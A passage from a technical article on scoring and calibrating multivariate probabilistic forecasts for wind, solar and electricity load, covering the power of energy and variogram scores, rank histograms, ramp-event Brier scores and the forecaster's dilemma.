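Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured the scores' statistical power, the probability that a test identifies a wrong forecast as worse than the truth. Let μ be the average daily gap between the two forecasts' scores, σ the standard deviation of that gap and n the number of independent test days. With a false-alarm rate of 5%,

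power = Φ(√n μ/σ − 1.645),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. A score that does not respond to the error at all has a power of 0.05.

They simulated 19 types of error: 11 in the marginal distributions, six in the correlations, and two in which the forecast had one peak too many or too few. Trajectories had between 16 and 4,096 values. For each type and length, they set the size of the error so that the logarithmic score would detect it with a power of 0.8 in 30 days. The logarithmic score is the natural benchmark because a likelihood comparison is the most powerful test between two known distributions.

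The table shows some of the results, averaged over trajectory lengths. Ranges cover errors in both directions.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all values | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Spread, all values | 0.45–0.52 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Spread, one value | 0.40–0.67 | 0.11–0.28 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.30–0.53 |
| Missing correlation, all pairs | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
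| Missing correlation, separate pairs | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Missing skewness | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Missing second peak | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Each figure is the best result across all the numbers of scenarios tried, which slightly inflates the low values. The CRPS is unaffected by correlation, so its 0.08 is due to chance, and the energy score's 0.11 for separate pairs is barely better. The Dawid–Sebastiani score did best on correlations, but those tests used normally distributed data.

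The CRPS and the energy score were good at detecting errors in the mean. The variogram score was poor at this but good at detecting errors in spread, so Marcotte and colleagues describe it as complementary to the other two. No score detected a missing second peak.

The low powers for missing correlations were measured on small errors. With 16 values, the forecaster overlooked a correlation of 0.21 between every pair. With 4,096 values, the correlation was only 0.0012, which the logarithmic score can detect because it combines the evidence from millions of pairs. Errors in neighbouring hours of a wind forecast are usually much more strongly correlated. When Marcotte and colleagues increased the missing correlation for 16 values, every score except the CRPS reached full power, although the energy score had less power than the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores up to a correlation of about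 0.4.

### Errors that cost a solar producer money

Marcotte and colleagues also tested the scores on a decision problem. The manager of 137 solar plants decides a day ahead which plants to run, up to a limit of 50, and how much electricity to promise in each period. Every unit promised but not delivered costs ten times the price of a unit sold. For a given choice of plants, the best promise is therefore the 10% quantile of their total output, which depends on how the plants' outputs move together. A forecast that treats the plants as independent makes the total look too certain, so the manager promises too much.

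The true distribution is unknown for real plants, so the researchers fitted a forecasting model to solar data and treated its forecast as the true distribution. Each trajectory covered 12 hours in ten-minute steps and contained 9,864 values. They used 100 scenarios and 30 test days, and introduced three kinds of error into the forecast.

| Damage to the forecast | Loss of profit | Power: CRPS | Power: energy | Power: variogram |
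|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations broken | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The logarithmic score detected all three errors with a power of 1.0. Each of the other scores missed at least one error that cost money, and the energy and variogram scores had the lowest power against the most expensive error.

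The added constant is small compared with the average forecast value of about 3. Marcotte and colleagues suggest that the energy score did not detect it because the trajectories were so long. Darkness may be another reason, if some of the 12 hours fell at night. When output is certain to be zero, a forecast of 0.05 always adds 0.05 to the CRPS for that value. The energy score squares the errors before summing them, so 0.05² has little effect next to the much larger squared errors at midday. Commitments to supply power in dark hours, which the plants cannot meet, would also help explain why such a small error was so expensive.

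The exact powers are uncertain. The researchers used the same 100 trajectories as both outcomes and scenarios, which biases the powers upward, and the paper's appendix gives lower values for some cases: 0.30 to 0.37 for the multiplied forecast, and 0.10 for the energy score with the added constant. The perfect result for broken correlations did not hold on other data. On hourly electricity data, the energy score had a power of 0.35 and the variogram score 0.71, and on air pollution data both were near 0.3.

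The profit losses are also specific to this decision. In *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, Manoharan (2026) found that a 12% better energy score changed the cost of single-period power plant dispatch by less than 0.1%.

### Test days, trajectory length and number of scenarios

Ziel and Berk disagree with Marcotte and colleagues in large part because their studies used different numbers of test days. The expected Diebold–Mariano statistic grows with √n. Ziel and Berk obtained a statistic of 4 after 512 outcomes for a correlation error of about 0.4, which corresponds to about 1 after 30 outcomes. By the formula above, the power is then about 0.25. Raising it to 0.8 would take roughly 200 independent days, or more than 1,000 if the power after 30 days is only 0.11.

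The longer the trajectory, the more scenarios are needed for the energy score to detect an error in one value. Suppose a trajectory has d independent, normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecaster gets the mean of one value wrong by 1. The expected energy score rises by about 1/√(8d), because one error barely lengthens a distance that combines d squared differences. Random variation in the outcomes also affects the score difference between this forecast and a correct one, but that effect shrinks at the same rate, so length alone would not hide the error. However, estimating the score from M scenarios adds a random error of about 0.7/√M, whatever the trajectory's length.

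With 24 values and 100 scenarios, the rise and the random error are both about 0.07 on a single day, and averaging over days soon separates them. With 9,864 values, the rise is only 0.004 and the random error is still 0.07, so the number of scenarios must grow with the number of values. Marcotte and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The CRPS and the energy score detected errors in the mean when there were more scenarios than values. When there were fewer, their power fell below 0.2, and matching the logarithmic score would have taken about 300 test days.

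The variogram score needs fewer scenarios because it uses them only to estimate an average for each pair. In the shower experiment, 16 or 32 scenarios gave Ziel and Berk nearly the same variogram results as 16,384. The energy score needed about 1,000 for three of the wrong forecasts, and for the two hardest even 16,384 may have been too few. (Their shortcut for computing the energy score adds some noise.)

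A small scenario set biases the variogram score, however. The score squares an estimated average, so the variance of that estimate adds to the result and penalises forecasts whose scenarios vary more. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) describes a correction that replaces the squared average with the product of averages from two independent batches. With 1,000 scenarios per batch, the correction changed the relative differences between dependence models by less than 0.062 percentage points. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of scenarios, so it would be 100 times larger with 10 scenarios than with 1,000. Comparisons between forecasters should at least use the same number of scenarios for each.

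Published comparisons often fall well short of these requirements. Marcotte and colleagues reviewed recent machine-learning papers and found that tests on a common electricity data set used 8,880 values per trajectory, between 100 and 1,000 scenarios, and only seven test windows, although the data covered 5,790 time points. *WIRED* (2026) shows the consequence in a small test that compared fixed and regularly updated dependence for four stock indices on eight forecast dates. The energy score favoured the fixed version and the variogram score favoured the updated one, but both differences were below 1% and the stated uncertainty of each score was more than half the score.

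### Which scores to combine

The evidence supports using the CRPS for each hour and site, the variogram score of order 0.5 for the dependence between them, and the energy score as a strictly proper check on the whole trajectory. The preference for order 0.5 rests mainly on Alexander and colleagues' financial data, since the solar test used order 1. If every forecaster supplies a joint density, the logarithmic score should come first. In a small simulation, *MVG-CRPS* (2024) also found the logarithmic score more sensitive than the energy score to errors in correlation.

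Differences in trajectory scores are hard to attribute to dependence. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) recommends treating a low CRPS with a high energy score as a sign of wrong dependence over time. But no fixed value of the energy score counts as high, and by Pinson and Tastu's limit, a forecast with completely wrong dependence may score only a few percent worse. A poor variogram score is ambiguous too, because errors in spread also affect it strongly.

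A more direct method keeps the marginal distributions fixed and changes only the dependence. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) does this for weather forecasts by shuffling the ensemble members' values separately at each station and scoring the forecast again. Wind and solar evaluators could shuffle the scenarios for each hour or site in the same way. If the score hardly gets worse, either the forecast dependence added little or the test is too small to show its benefit. *Learning joint predictive distributions* instead swaps the correlation matrices between forecasts made at different times, to test whether dependence that varies from day to day is useful.

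The variogram score can also be split by type of pair. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) calculates one score from pairs of values in different series at the same time and another from pairs at different times in the same series. For a group of wind farms, this separates errors in how the farms' outputs vary together from errors in how each farm's output changes over the day.

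The solar manager's profit depended on the total output of the plants, so it would be sensible to add the CRPS of that total. It should not replace the other scores, because Koochali and co-authors (2022), cited by Marcotte and colleagues, found that the CRPS of a sum can fail to distinguish a naive forecast from a state-of-the-art one. Scoring small subsets of hours or sites also helps when there are few scenarios, provided each subset has fewer values than there are scenarios.

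## Checking the calibration and realism of trajectories

A trajectory score can rank forecasters, but it does not show what is wrong with a forecast, and even the top-ranked forecaster may be badly calibrated. A rank histogram reveals such faults in forecasts for a single hour. But whole trajectories have no natural order, because a day with a windy morning and a calm evening is neither higher nor lower than the reverse. Evaluators therefore reduce each trajectory to a single number before ranking it.

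### From a trajectory to a rank

Gneiting and co-authors set out the general method in 2008:

1. Choose a function, known as a pre-rank function, that turns a trajectory into a number, such as its total energy.
2. Apply it to the observed trajectory and to each of the M scenarios.
3. Record the rank of the observed number among all M + 1 numbers, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat this for many days and plot how often each rank occurs.

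As with a single hour, a calibrated forecast makes every rank equally likely, whichever function the evaluator chooses. But a flat histogram is evidence of calibration only for the feature that function measures.

Suppose the observations come from set A in the two-hour example, and each day a forecaster draws nine scenarios at random from set B. The rank histogram for each hour is flat. But every scenario totals 100 MWh, while the observed total is 40 or 160 MWh and so always has rank 1 or 10. If the function is the size of the change between the two hours, its value is 60 MW for every scenario and 0 for the observation, so the observation always has rank 1.

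### Multivariate rank, average rank and band depth

The multivariate rank pools the observed trajectory with the scenarios and counts, for each trajectory, how many in the pool are at or below it in every hour. This works for two or three hours but fails for longer trajectories, because they nearly always cross. With 24 independent hours, the chance that one trajectory stays below another all day is about 1 in 17 million. Dependence between hours raises this chance, but most trajectories still tie at the lowest count, and breaking the ties at random flattens the rank histogram. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, simulated trajectories of 15 values with 19 scenarios. The histogram looked almost flat even when the scenarios had half or twice the correct standard deviation, and larger scenario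 sets did not solve the problem.

They proposed two alternatives. The average rank is the mean of a trajectory's ranks in the separate hours. Its histogram reacts to bias and incorrect spread in the same way as a single-hour histogram, but it also reacts to dependence. If the ranks in any two of d hours have correlation ρ, and the rank in one hour has variance σ², then the average rank has variance

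σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/d).

If each hour's observed rank has variance σ² and the ranks of any two hours have a correlation of 0.5, the observed average rank over 24 hours has variance 0.52σ². If the forecaster draws the hours independently, the average rank of a scenario has variance of only 0.04σ². The standard deviation of the observed average rank is then about 3.5 times that of the scenarios, so the observation often falls at one of the extremes and the histogram is U-shaped. Hourly distributions that are too narrow also produce a U shape, so evaluators should check the individual hours first.

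Band depth measures how central a trajectory is. A trajectory with rank r among the M + 1 trajectories in a given hour has depth (r − 1)(M + 1 − r) in that hour, which is the number of pairs that enclose it. Band depth is the average of this value over all hours. With 19 scenarios, a trajectory in the middle has depth 90 for the hour and one at the edge has depth 0. Bias makes the observation outlying whether the forecasts are too high or too low, so the histogram cannot show the direction of the bias. If the hours in the scenarios are too weakly correlated, each scenario moves between the middle and the edge and ends up with a medium depth. A real day is more likely to stay central or outlying throughout, which makes the histogram U-shaped.

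### Spanning trees and transport distances

Another approach treats each trajectory as a point in a space with one dimension per hour. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the points. The evaluator leaves out each trajectory in turn, including the observed one, and measures the tree through the rest. The length obtained without the observation is then ranked among the other lengths. Leaving out an outlying point shortens the tree most, so an outlying observation gets a low rank.

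This tree ignores the probabilities of the scenarios, which can be very unequal. Sari (2017), in *Scenario generation quality assessment for two-stage stochastic programs*, describes a method that divides the forecast distribution at three times of day into a lower tail of 10%, a middle of 80% and an upper tail of 10%. The method produces 27 scenarios, with probabilities from roughly 0.1% to 51%. To handle such sets, Sari, Lee, Ryan and Woodruff developed a histogram based on the mass transportation distance,

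D = Σ_s p_s ‖x_s − y‖,

which is the cost of moving all the scenarios' probability to the observation y. The evaluator then swaps the observation with each scenario in turn, gives the observation that scenario's probability, and recalculates the distance. The largest distance gets rank 1, so low ranks again mean that the observation was outlying.

| Function | Scenarios too narrow / too wide | Scenarios biased | Hours too weakly / too strongly linked | What can stay hidden |
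|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate rank | U / hump, for a few hours only | Slope | U / hump, for a few hours only | Almost any fault in long trajectories |
| Average rank | U / hump | Slope | U / hump | Opposite biases in different hours |
| Band depth | Low ranks / high ranks | Low ranks | U / hump | The direction of a bias |
| Minimum spanning tree | Low ranks / high ranks | Low ranks | Mostly high ranks / low ranks | Bias offset by excess width |
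| Mass transportation distance | Low ranks / high ranks | Low ranks | Mostly high ranks / low ranks | Bias offset by excess width |

The last two functions behave almost identically when scenarios are equally likely. In Sari's simulations, both histograms looked flat when the scenarios had twice the correct variance and their mean was too high by one standard deviation of the observations. Evaluators can prevent this by first subtracting the average error for each hour. Both histograms also looked fairly flat when the scenarios had 1.5 times the correct variance and changed too smoothly from hour to hour. A mixture of scenarios that are too smooth and too jagged produces a hump in the transport histogram.

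Errors in forecast dependence can also cancel within a single trajectory. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated observations whose correlations oscillated around the forecast correlations as the time lag grew. The average-rank histogram was flat, but the spanning-tree histogram clearly showed the error. When the observed correlations instead decayed more slowly than forecast, the average-rank histogram showed the error most clearly and the spanning-tree histogram was almost flat.

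Another test used temperature trajectories for Berlin on 823 days, with three methods of linking the forecast errors at 12 lead times. All three gave similar, nearly calibrated distributions at each lead time. Treating the errors as independent produced a U-shaped average-rank histogram, and on any given day at least half the trajectories tied for the lowest multivariate rank. Copying the dependence from the weather ensemble made the histograms considerably flatter, and drawing errors from a multivariate normal distribution fitted to past errors brought them closest to flat.

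The transport histogram can be uneven even for a perfect forecast when the scenarios are chosen to represent parts of the distribution instead of being drawn at random. Suppose a wind farm will produce 30, 50 or 70 MW in one hour, with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and the forecaster issues exactly these three scenarios and probabilities. Although this forecast is perfect, the observation takes one of the two highest of the four ranks on 93% of days. Sari's simulation avoided this problem by assigning unequal probabilities at random to randomly drawn scenarios. In the 27-scenario method, however, the improbable scenarios are the extreme ones, as in the wind farm example.

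Sari evaluated sets of scenarios on 343 days of wind power from the Bonneville Power Administration, which markets electricity in the Pacific Northwest. The set with the best mean energy score, 0.294, was made by dividing the distribution into three roughly equal parts, but its observations took the lowest rank too often. Sari attributes this to excessive dependence over time. The flattest rank histogram came from a set built with quantile regression and a Gaussian copula, which had the worst energy score, 0.317. Even so, a test rejected uniformity at the 1% level for all four sets whose histograms Sari presents. The quantile-regression scenarios were equally likely random draws, so their histograms are easier to interpret than those of the other two sets.

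### Functions with a plain meaning

Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, argue that evaluators should choose functions whose histograms are easy to interpret, and use several of them. The simplest depend only on the trajectory itself. For wind and solar scenarios, useful choices include:

- Total energy. A slope means that the daily total is biased. A U means that the forecast spread of the total is too narrow, often because the hours or sites are too weakly linked.
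- Largest ramp, the biggest change between neighbouring hours. Too many low ranks mean that the scenarios are too jagged, and too many high ranks that they are too smooth.
- Spread between sites, such as the standard deviation of output across wind farms, after dividing by capacity. Too many low ranks mean that the farms differ too much in the scenarios.

Evaluators can also rank the number of hours above a threshold, which comes close to checking particular events.

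Allen and colleagues propose a function that measures dependence between values h hours apart in a trajectory. It takes half the average squared difference between these values, divides it by the variance of all values in the trajectory, and reverses the sign so that a higher result means stronger dependence. The division is needed because either strong dependence or low overall variability can make the differences small. In their simulations, the function responded to errors in correlation but not to errors in the mean or spread.

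They then examined wind speed forecasts five days ahead for 1,056 grid points in central Europe, with 11 scenarios and 1,045 test cases. Correcting the distribution at each point, then reordering the values to match the weather ensemble, made the band-depth histogram much flatter. But the dependence histogram showed a problem that band depth alone would have missed. Neighbouring points were still too weakly linked, and the correction had not improved this at all. The Schaake shuffle, which takes the ordering from past observations, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

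Functions that measure nearly the same thing add little. In this study, the ranks from the average-rank function and the simple mean had a correlation of 0.95, whereas band depth was almost uncorrelated with every other function. Using many functions also increases the chance of a false alarm. Allen and colleagues control for this with e-values, which accumulate evidence day by day. With 11 scenarios, a calibrated forecast gives each of the 12 ranks a probability of 1/12. If an evaluator estimates from past ranks that the highest rank has a probability of 1/4, its next occurrence multiplies the accumulated evidence against calibration by three. For day-ahead forecasts, the evaluator can check this evidence every day and reject calibration at the 5% level once it reaches 20, or 60 when testing three functions. Forecasts for several days ahead overlap, so the threshold is higher, about 262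 for the three functions in the wind study.

Developers can also use pre-rank functions in training. *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization* (2025) notes that they have mainly been diagnostic tools and adds them to the training objective. Evaluators should also test such a model with functions it was not trained on, because calibration for total energy, for example, does not guarantee realistic ramps.

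### Using a score as the function

Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, use a proper score as the pre-rank function. If the forecast F is right, the score of the observed trajectory y should look like the scores that F would get if its own scenarios X came true. They calculate

u = P(S(F, X) ≤ S(F, y)),

the probability that a trajectory drawn from the forecast would have scored no worse than the observation. For a calibrated forecast, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram that rises to the right means that the outcomes score worse than the forecaster expected, so the forecasts are overconfident. One that falls to the right means they are underconfident. A U means that the forecaster fails to distinguish easy days from hard ones.

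With the energy score, the deduction for spread is the same for every trajectory and drops out. The calculation then requires only scenarios:

1. Draw two separate sets of scenarios from the forecast.
2. Measure the average distance from the observation to the first set.
3. Measure the same distance for each scenario in the second set.
4. Take u as the share of scenarios in the second set whose distance is no greater than the observation's.

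The separate sets matter when there are few scenarios. If the evaluator compares 20 scenarios with themselves, each scenario's average distance includes its zero distance to itself, which lowers that average by 5%, while the observation's average includes no such zero. This helps explain why Allen and colleagues, who used one set, found that the energy-score histogram had nearly the same shape whatever the fault.

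A simpler version of the test, the entropy test, compares only the means. It subtracts the score the forecaster expected from the score obtained and tests whether the average difference is zero. A positive average indicates overconfidence. Knüppel and colleagues compared both versions in simulations with 20 variables, 50 periods and two sets of 5,000 draws from each forecast. The forecast was a multivariate normal distribution with standard deviations of 1 and correlations of 0.5. The table shows how often each test detected an error at the 5% level.

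| True distribution | Average rank | Energy score, mean | Energy score, histogram | Log score, mean | Log score, histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Correlations of 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Heavier tails | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

With 200 periods, the energy-score histogram detected the error in correlation 91% of the time and the energy-score mean only 9%, because correlation affects the day-to-day variation in the distances more than their average. The histogram test was more powerful with the logarithmic score, but that score requires a forecast density.

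Averages can also hide errors that change over time. In forecasts of US growth, inflation and interest rates, a model with constant volatility produced distributions that were too narrow before the mid-1980s and too wide in the calm decades that followed. The entropy test did not reject calibration for this model, but the histogram test clearly did. A plot of u over time showed when each fault occurred, and a similar plot for wind or solar forecasts could reveal faults that alternate between seasons.

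In *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors*, Buchner, Jobst and colleagues (2026) applied the energy-score histogram to 24-hour-ahead forecasts of the east–west and north–south components of wind at 60 German stations. They compared seven methods over 944 days. A neural network had the best energy, variogram and logarithmic scores but the least uniform histogram, with too many values in the last bin. Its reliability index, the total deviation from a flat histogram, was 0.136. The best-calibrated method, a vine copula that builds the joint distribution from pairs of variables, had an index of 0.019. This is close to the value of about 0.013 that a calibrated forecast would produce by chance if all the cases were independent.

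By the definition of u, a falling histogram is a sign of underconfidence, although Buchner and colleagues interpret it as overconfidence. The full last bin means that large errors were more frequent than the neural network's forecasts implied. The network's energy score was still 3% better than the vine copula's, so it probably predicted the wind more accurately.

### Resembling history and forecasting tomorrow

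Studies of generative models, which learn to produce new series from examples, often check whether the scenarios look like historical data. Someone scheduling power plants for tomorrow also needs scenarios that are right given today's weather forecast. Papers often treat these as one requirement, but a set of scenarios can meet either without the other.

*Validation Methods for Energy Time Series Scenarios from Deep Generative Models* (2021) examines how researchers check for resemblance. The study trained three types of model on German wind and solar output from 2013 to 2015 and on intraday electricity prices from 2017 to 2019. Two were generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce series that another cannot tell from real ones. The third was a variational autoencoder, which learns a compressed description of real series and generates new ones from it. The researchers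 then applied four checks to the historical and generated data:

- The distribution of values shows whether high, low and zero output occur as often as they should. It ignores their order, so shuffling all the hours would leave it unchanged.
- Autocorrelation measures how closely output at one time is related to output some hours later.
- The power spectrum shows how much of the variation comes from slow and fast cycles.
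- Fluctuation analysis measures how the size of fluctuations grows with the length of the time window.

The study found that no single method characterises a scenario well enough, and recommended using several and interpreting the results with care when scenarios are short. For example, a 24-hour scenario contains only four pairs of hours that are 20 hours apart, and its spectrum cannot show cycles longer than a day.

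If a series' statistical behaviour does not change over time, its power spectrum can be calculated from its autocorrelation, so matching both is not independent evidence that a model is realistic. The spectrum and autocorrelation also stay the same if the series is reversed in time. A model could therefore produce slow declines followed by sudden rises when the real series has sudden drops followed by slow recoveries, and still pass both checks and the check of the distribution.

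Random historical days pass all four checks because they are real data, but they can be poor forecasts. Suppose half of all days are windy, with 80 MW in both hours, and half are calm, with 20 MW in both. The weather forecast identifies the type of day correctly 90% of the time. One forecaster ignores it and issues randomly chosen historical days. Another assigns 90% probability to the predicted type and 10% to the other. Over many days, half of each forecaster's scenarios are windy and half are calm, so both sets resemble history equally well when pooled. But the expected energy score is 21.2 MW for the random days and 7.6 MW for the forecaster who uses the weather forecast.

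Rank histograms pooled over all days do not reveal the difference either. If the climate and the installed capacity have not changed, tomorrow is exchangeable with a random historical day, so every pre-rank function gives a flat histogram. The score-based test also fails to detect the difference, because it tests auto-calibration, which an unchanging climatological forecast satisfies. The fault appears when the evaluator groups days by the weather forecast. With many scenarios, the observed total ranks in the upper half on 90% of the days predicted to be windy and in the lower half on 90% of those predicted to be calm.

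A good forecast can look unlike history on any particular day. If calm weather is certain, every scenario should be calm, even though the historical record contains many windy days. Checks that compare scenarios with history should therefore pool scenarios from many forecasts. These checks remain useful because scenarios can have the right distribution for each hour but jump unrealistically from one hour to the next.

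Evaluators can test whether scenarios contain information about a particular day by comparing the scenarios' score with that of random historical days from the same season. They can also score each observed day against the scenarios issued for a different day in that season. In the example, this swap raises the expected energy score of the forecaster who uses the weather forecast from 7.6 to 34.8 MW, while the score for random historical days stays at 21.2 MW. If the swap hardly changes a generative model's score, the model's scenarios contain little information about the coming day beyond its season, however realistic they look.

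## Judging forecasts of ramps, peaks and low output

Fast ramps, load peaks and long spells with little wind or sun put the most strain on a power system, but they make up few of the hours in an average score. If a wind farm has 50 ramp hours in a year and a forecaster cuts the average error in those hours from 20 to 10 MW, the average error over all 8,760 hours falls by only 0.06 MW. Slightly worse forecasts in the other hours would cancel that gain.

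Hour-by-hour errors can also favour a forecast with no sharp ramp. If output over four hours is 80, 80, 30 and 30 MW, a forecast that puts the drop one hour late (80, 80, 80, 30) has a total error of 50 MW. A smooth decline of 80, 65, 45 and 30 MW has a total error of 30 MW, although it gives no warning of a 50 MW drop within an hour. *Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events* (2025), a study of Belgian offshore wind, therefore also checks whether forecast and observed ramps match within set margins of time and power.

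### Turning a ramp into a yes-or-no event

Pinson and Girard proposed event-based verification for wind scenarios. The evaluator defines an event that either occurs in a trajectory or does not, and takes the share of scenarios containing it as its forecast probability. The Brier score then compares that probability with what happened. In Girard and Pinson (2014), in *Diagnostic approaches for scenarios of short-term wind power generation*, slides based on the same work, a ramp occurs around hour k if output varies by at least ξ within a window of about h hours:

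g(z) = 1 if max z_i − min z_i ≥ ξ, for i from k − h/2 to k + h/2, and 0 otherwise.

With J scenarios z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᴶ⁾, the forecast probability is P = (1/J) Σ g(z⁽ʲ⁾). The Brier score is the average of (P − g(z))² over all forecasts, where z is the observed trajectory.

For example, two forecasters each issue ten scenarios for the output of a 100 MW wind farm, with four hourly values per scenario. Their sets, C and D, contain the same three trajectories in different proportions.

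| Output (MW) | Largest change within one hour | Largest change within three hours | Scenarios in set C | Scenarios in set D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 30, 30 | 50 MW | 50 MW | 4 | 2 |
| 80, 55, 35, 30 | 25 MW | 50 MW | 3 | 2 |
| 80, 70, 60, 50 | 10 MW | 30 MW | 3 | 6 |

The farm then produces 80, 70, 45 and 30 MW, so its largest change is 25 MW within one hour and 50 MW within three.

| Definition of a ramp | Probability, C | Probability, D | Did it happen? | Brier score, C | Brier score, D |
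|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW within one hour | 70% | 40% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 40 MW within one hour | 40% | 20% | No | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 20 MW within three hours | 100% | 100% | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 40 MW within three hours | 70% | 40% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Set C scores better under two definitions, set D scores better under one, and they tie under the fourth. One day is too little to show which forecaster is better, but rankings can depend on the definition over many days too. Girard and Pinson warn that one can often find a measure that favours a given method, so evaluators should fix the threshold and window in advance and report results for several combinations. Girard and Pinson used changes of 20% of capacity within 3 and 6 hours, and of 40% and 50% within 12 hours.

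The slides compare three sets of 51 scenarios with the same hourly distributions, one built from a weather ensemble and two from Gaussian copulas with strong or weak links between hours. For the 50% ramp, the ensemble and the strongly linked copula separated likely ramps from unlikely ones equally well, but their calibration differed. The slides also apply the energy score to hour-to-hour changes instead of output. The weakly linked copula then scored 26% worse than the strongly linked one, compared with less than 2% worse on the ordinary energy score.

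Evaluators should compare the Brier score for a rare event with the score of climatology for the same event. If a ramp occurs on 3% of days, a forecaster who always gives 3% has a Brier score of 0.029, and one who always gives zero has 0.030. Both look excellent next to the scores in the table. Small scenario sets are also too coarse for rare events. When an event has a true probability of 2%, a set of ten scenarios will miss it 82% of the time, and even a set of 100 will miss it 13% of the time.

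### Which ramps, peaks and calm spells count

Solar studies use different thresholds to define a ramp. *SolarBench* (2026), a benchmark for very short-term solar forecasts, counts a ramp when the clear-sky index, the ratio of measured sunlight to what a cloudless sky would give, changes by more than 0.1. *FarSky* requires a change of more than 0.14. *Ultra-Short-Term Photovoltaic Ramp Forecasting via Physics-Guided Generative Sky Video Prediction* (2026) requires a change of at least 20% of installed capacity. Success rates from these studies are therefore not comparable.

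*FarSky* counts a ramp as predicted if at least 25% of the trajectories contain it, allowing a timing error of three minutes. It generates four trajectories, so only one needs to contain the ramp. This rule gives the same credit to probabilities of 25% and 100%, whereas the Brier score distinguishes them.

For load, Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, studied 200 low-voltage feeders, the local lines that supply homes and small businesses. They defined a peak as a one-hour average above 40% of the feeder's maximum, a low threshold that about 16% of the observations exceeded. They then calculated recall, the share of actual peaks that a forecast caught, and precision, the share of predicted peaks that were real. The point forecast of Chronos-2, a general-purpose time-series model, had a recall of 72%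 and a precision of 79%. When they used its 95% quantile to predict peaks, recall rose to 98% but precision fell to 38%. Which is better depends on what an overload costs compared with an unnecessary intervention. (The four-day forecasts used weather data from only one to three hours ahead, so results in operation would probably be worse.)

The definition of a calm spell also needs a minimum duration. *Assessing the risk of future Dunkelflaute events for Germany* (2025) maps the risk of output below 6% of capacity for 48 hours (*Dunkelflaute* is German for a dark, calm spell). As with sets A and B, separate forecasts for each day are not enough to give the probability of the whole spell. If each of two days has a 20% chance of very low output, the chance of very low output on both is 4% when the days are independent, but can be anywhere from 0 to 20% when they are not.

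### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that scoring only the cases in which an extreme occurred rewards forecasters who always predict one. This problem can arise when people respond to a blackout or near miss by asking who predicted it.

Suppose each day has a 10% chance of a severe ramp, nobody can tell which days are riskier, and ten ramps occur over 100 days. An honest forecaster gives a probability of 10% every day, and an alarmist gives 100%.

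| Forecaster | Brier score, ten ramp days only | Brier score, all 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Alarmist | 0 | 0.90 |

The same thing happens with full distributions. Lerch and colleagues drew 10,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean that changed with each draw, so that the outcomes overall had mean 0 and variance 1. The perfect forecaster knew each draw's mean, the unconditional forecaster always issued the overall distribution, and the extremist added 2.5 to the correct mean.

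| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scores best when only the top 5% of outcomes are evaluated. In general, if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to w(y)g(y) instead of the true density g(y). Dropping all days below a threshold sets their weight to zero, so the best report assigns no probability to outcomes below the threshold. The problem is worst when extremes are hard to predict.

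Selecting cases by outcome also creates the bias already seen in calibration checks. Extremes then appear underpredicted, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out. In the simulation above, the perfect forecaster's 90% intervals contain only about 49% of the outcomes above 1.64.

Kaas and colleagues found that every model had lower coverage at observed peaks than overall, and that Chronos-2's average error rose from 3.8 kW overall to 7.3 kW at consumption peaks. A perfect forecaster could show the same pattern, because the peaks are selected by outcome. They added precision and recall because such figures do not penalise false peaks. *SolarBench* reports recall over observed ramps only, so it does not count false alarms. *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* (2026) reports a CRPS skill of 0.44 on 334 ramp samples, against at most 0.34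 for the alternatives. It selects these samples by how the irradiance changed, which would favour forecasts that exaggerate the chance of a ramp.

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, trained models on such a score to correct two-day-ahead wind speed forecasts for 124 stations in the United Kingdom. They gave more weight to cases with high observed speeds. On test cases above the 90th percentile, the CRPS was 26% better than with ordinary training. But over all cases the Brier score for exceeding that threshold was 18% worse, because the model predicted high winds far too often.

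### Threshold-weighted scores

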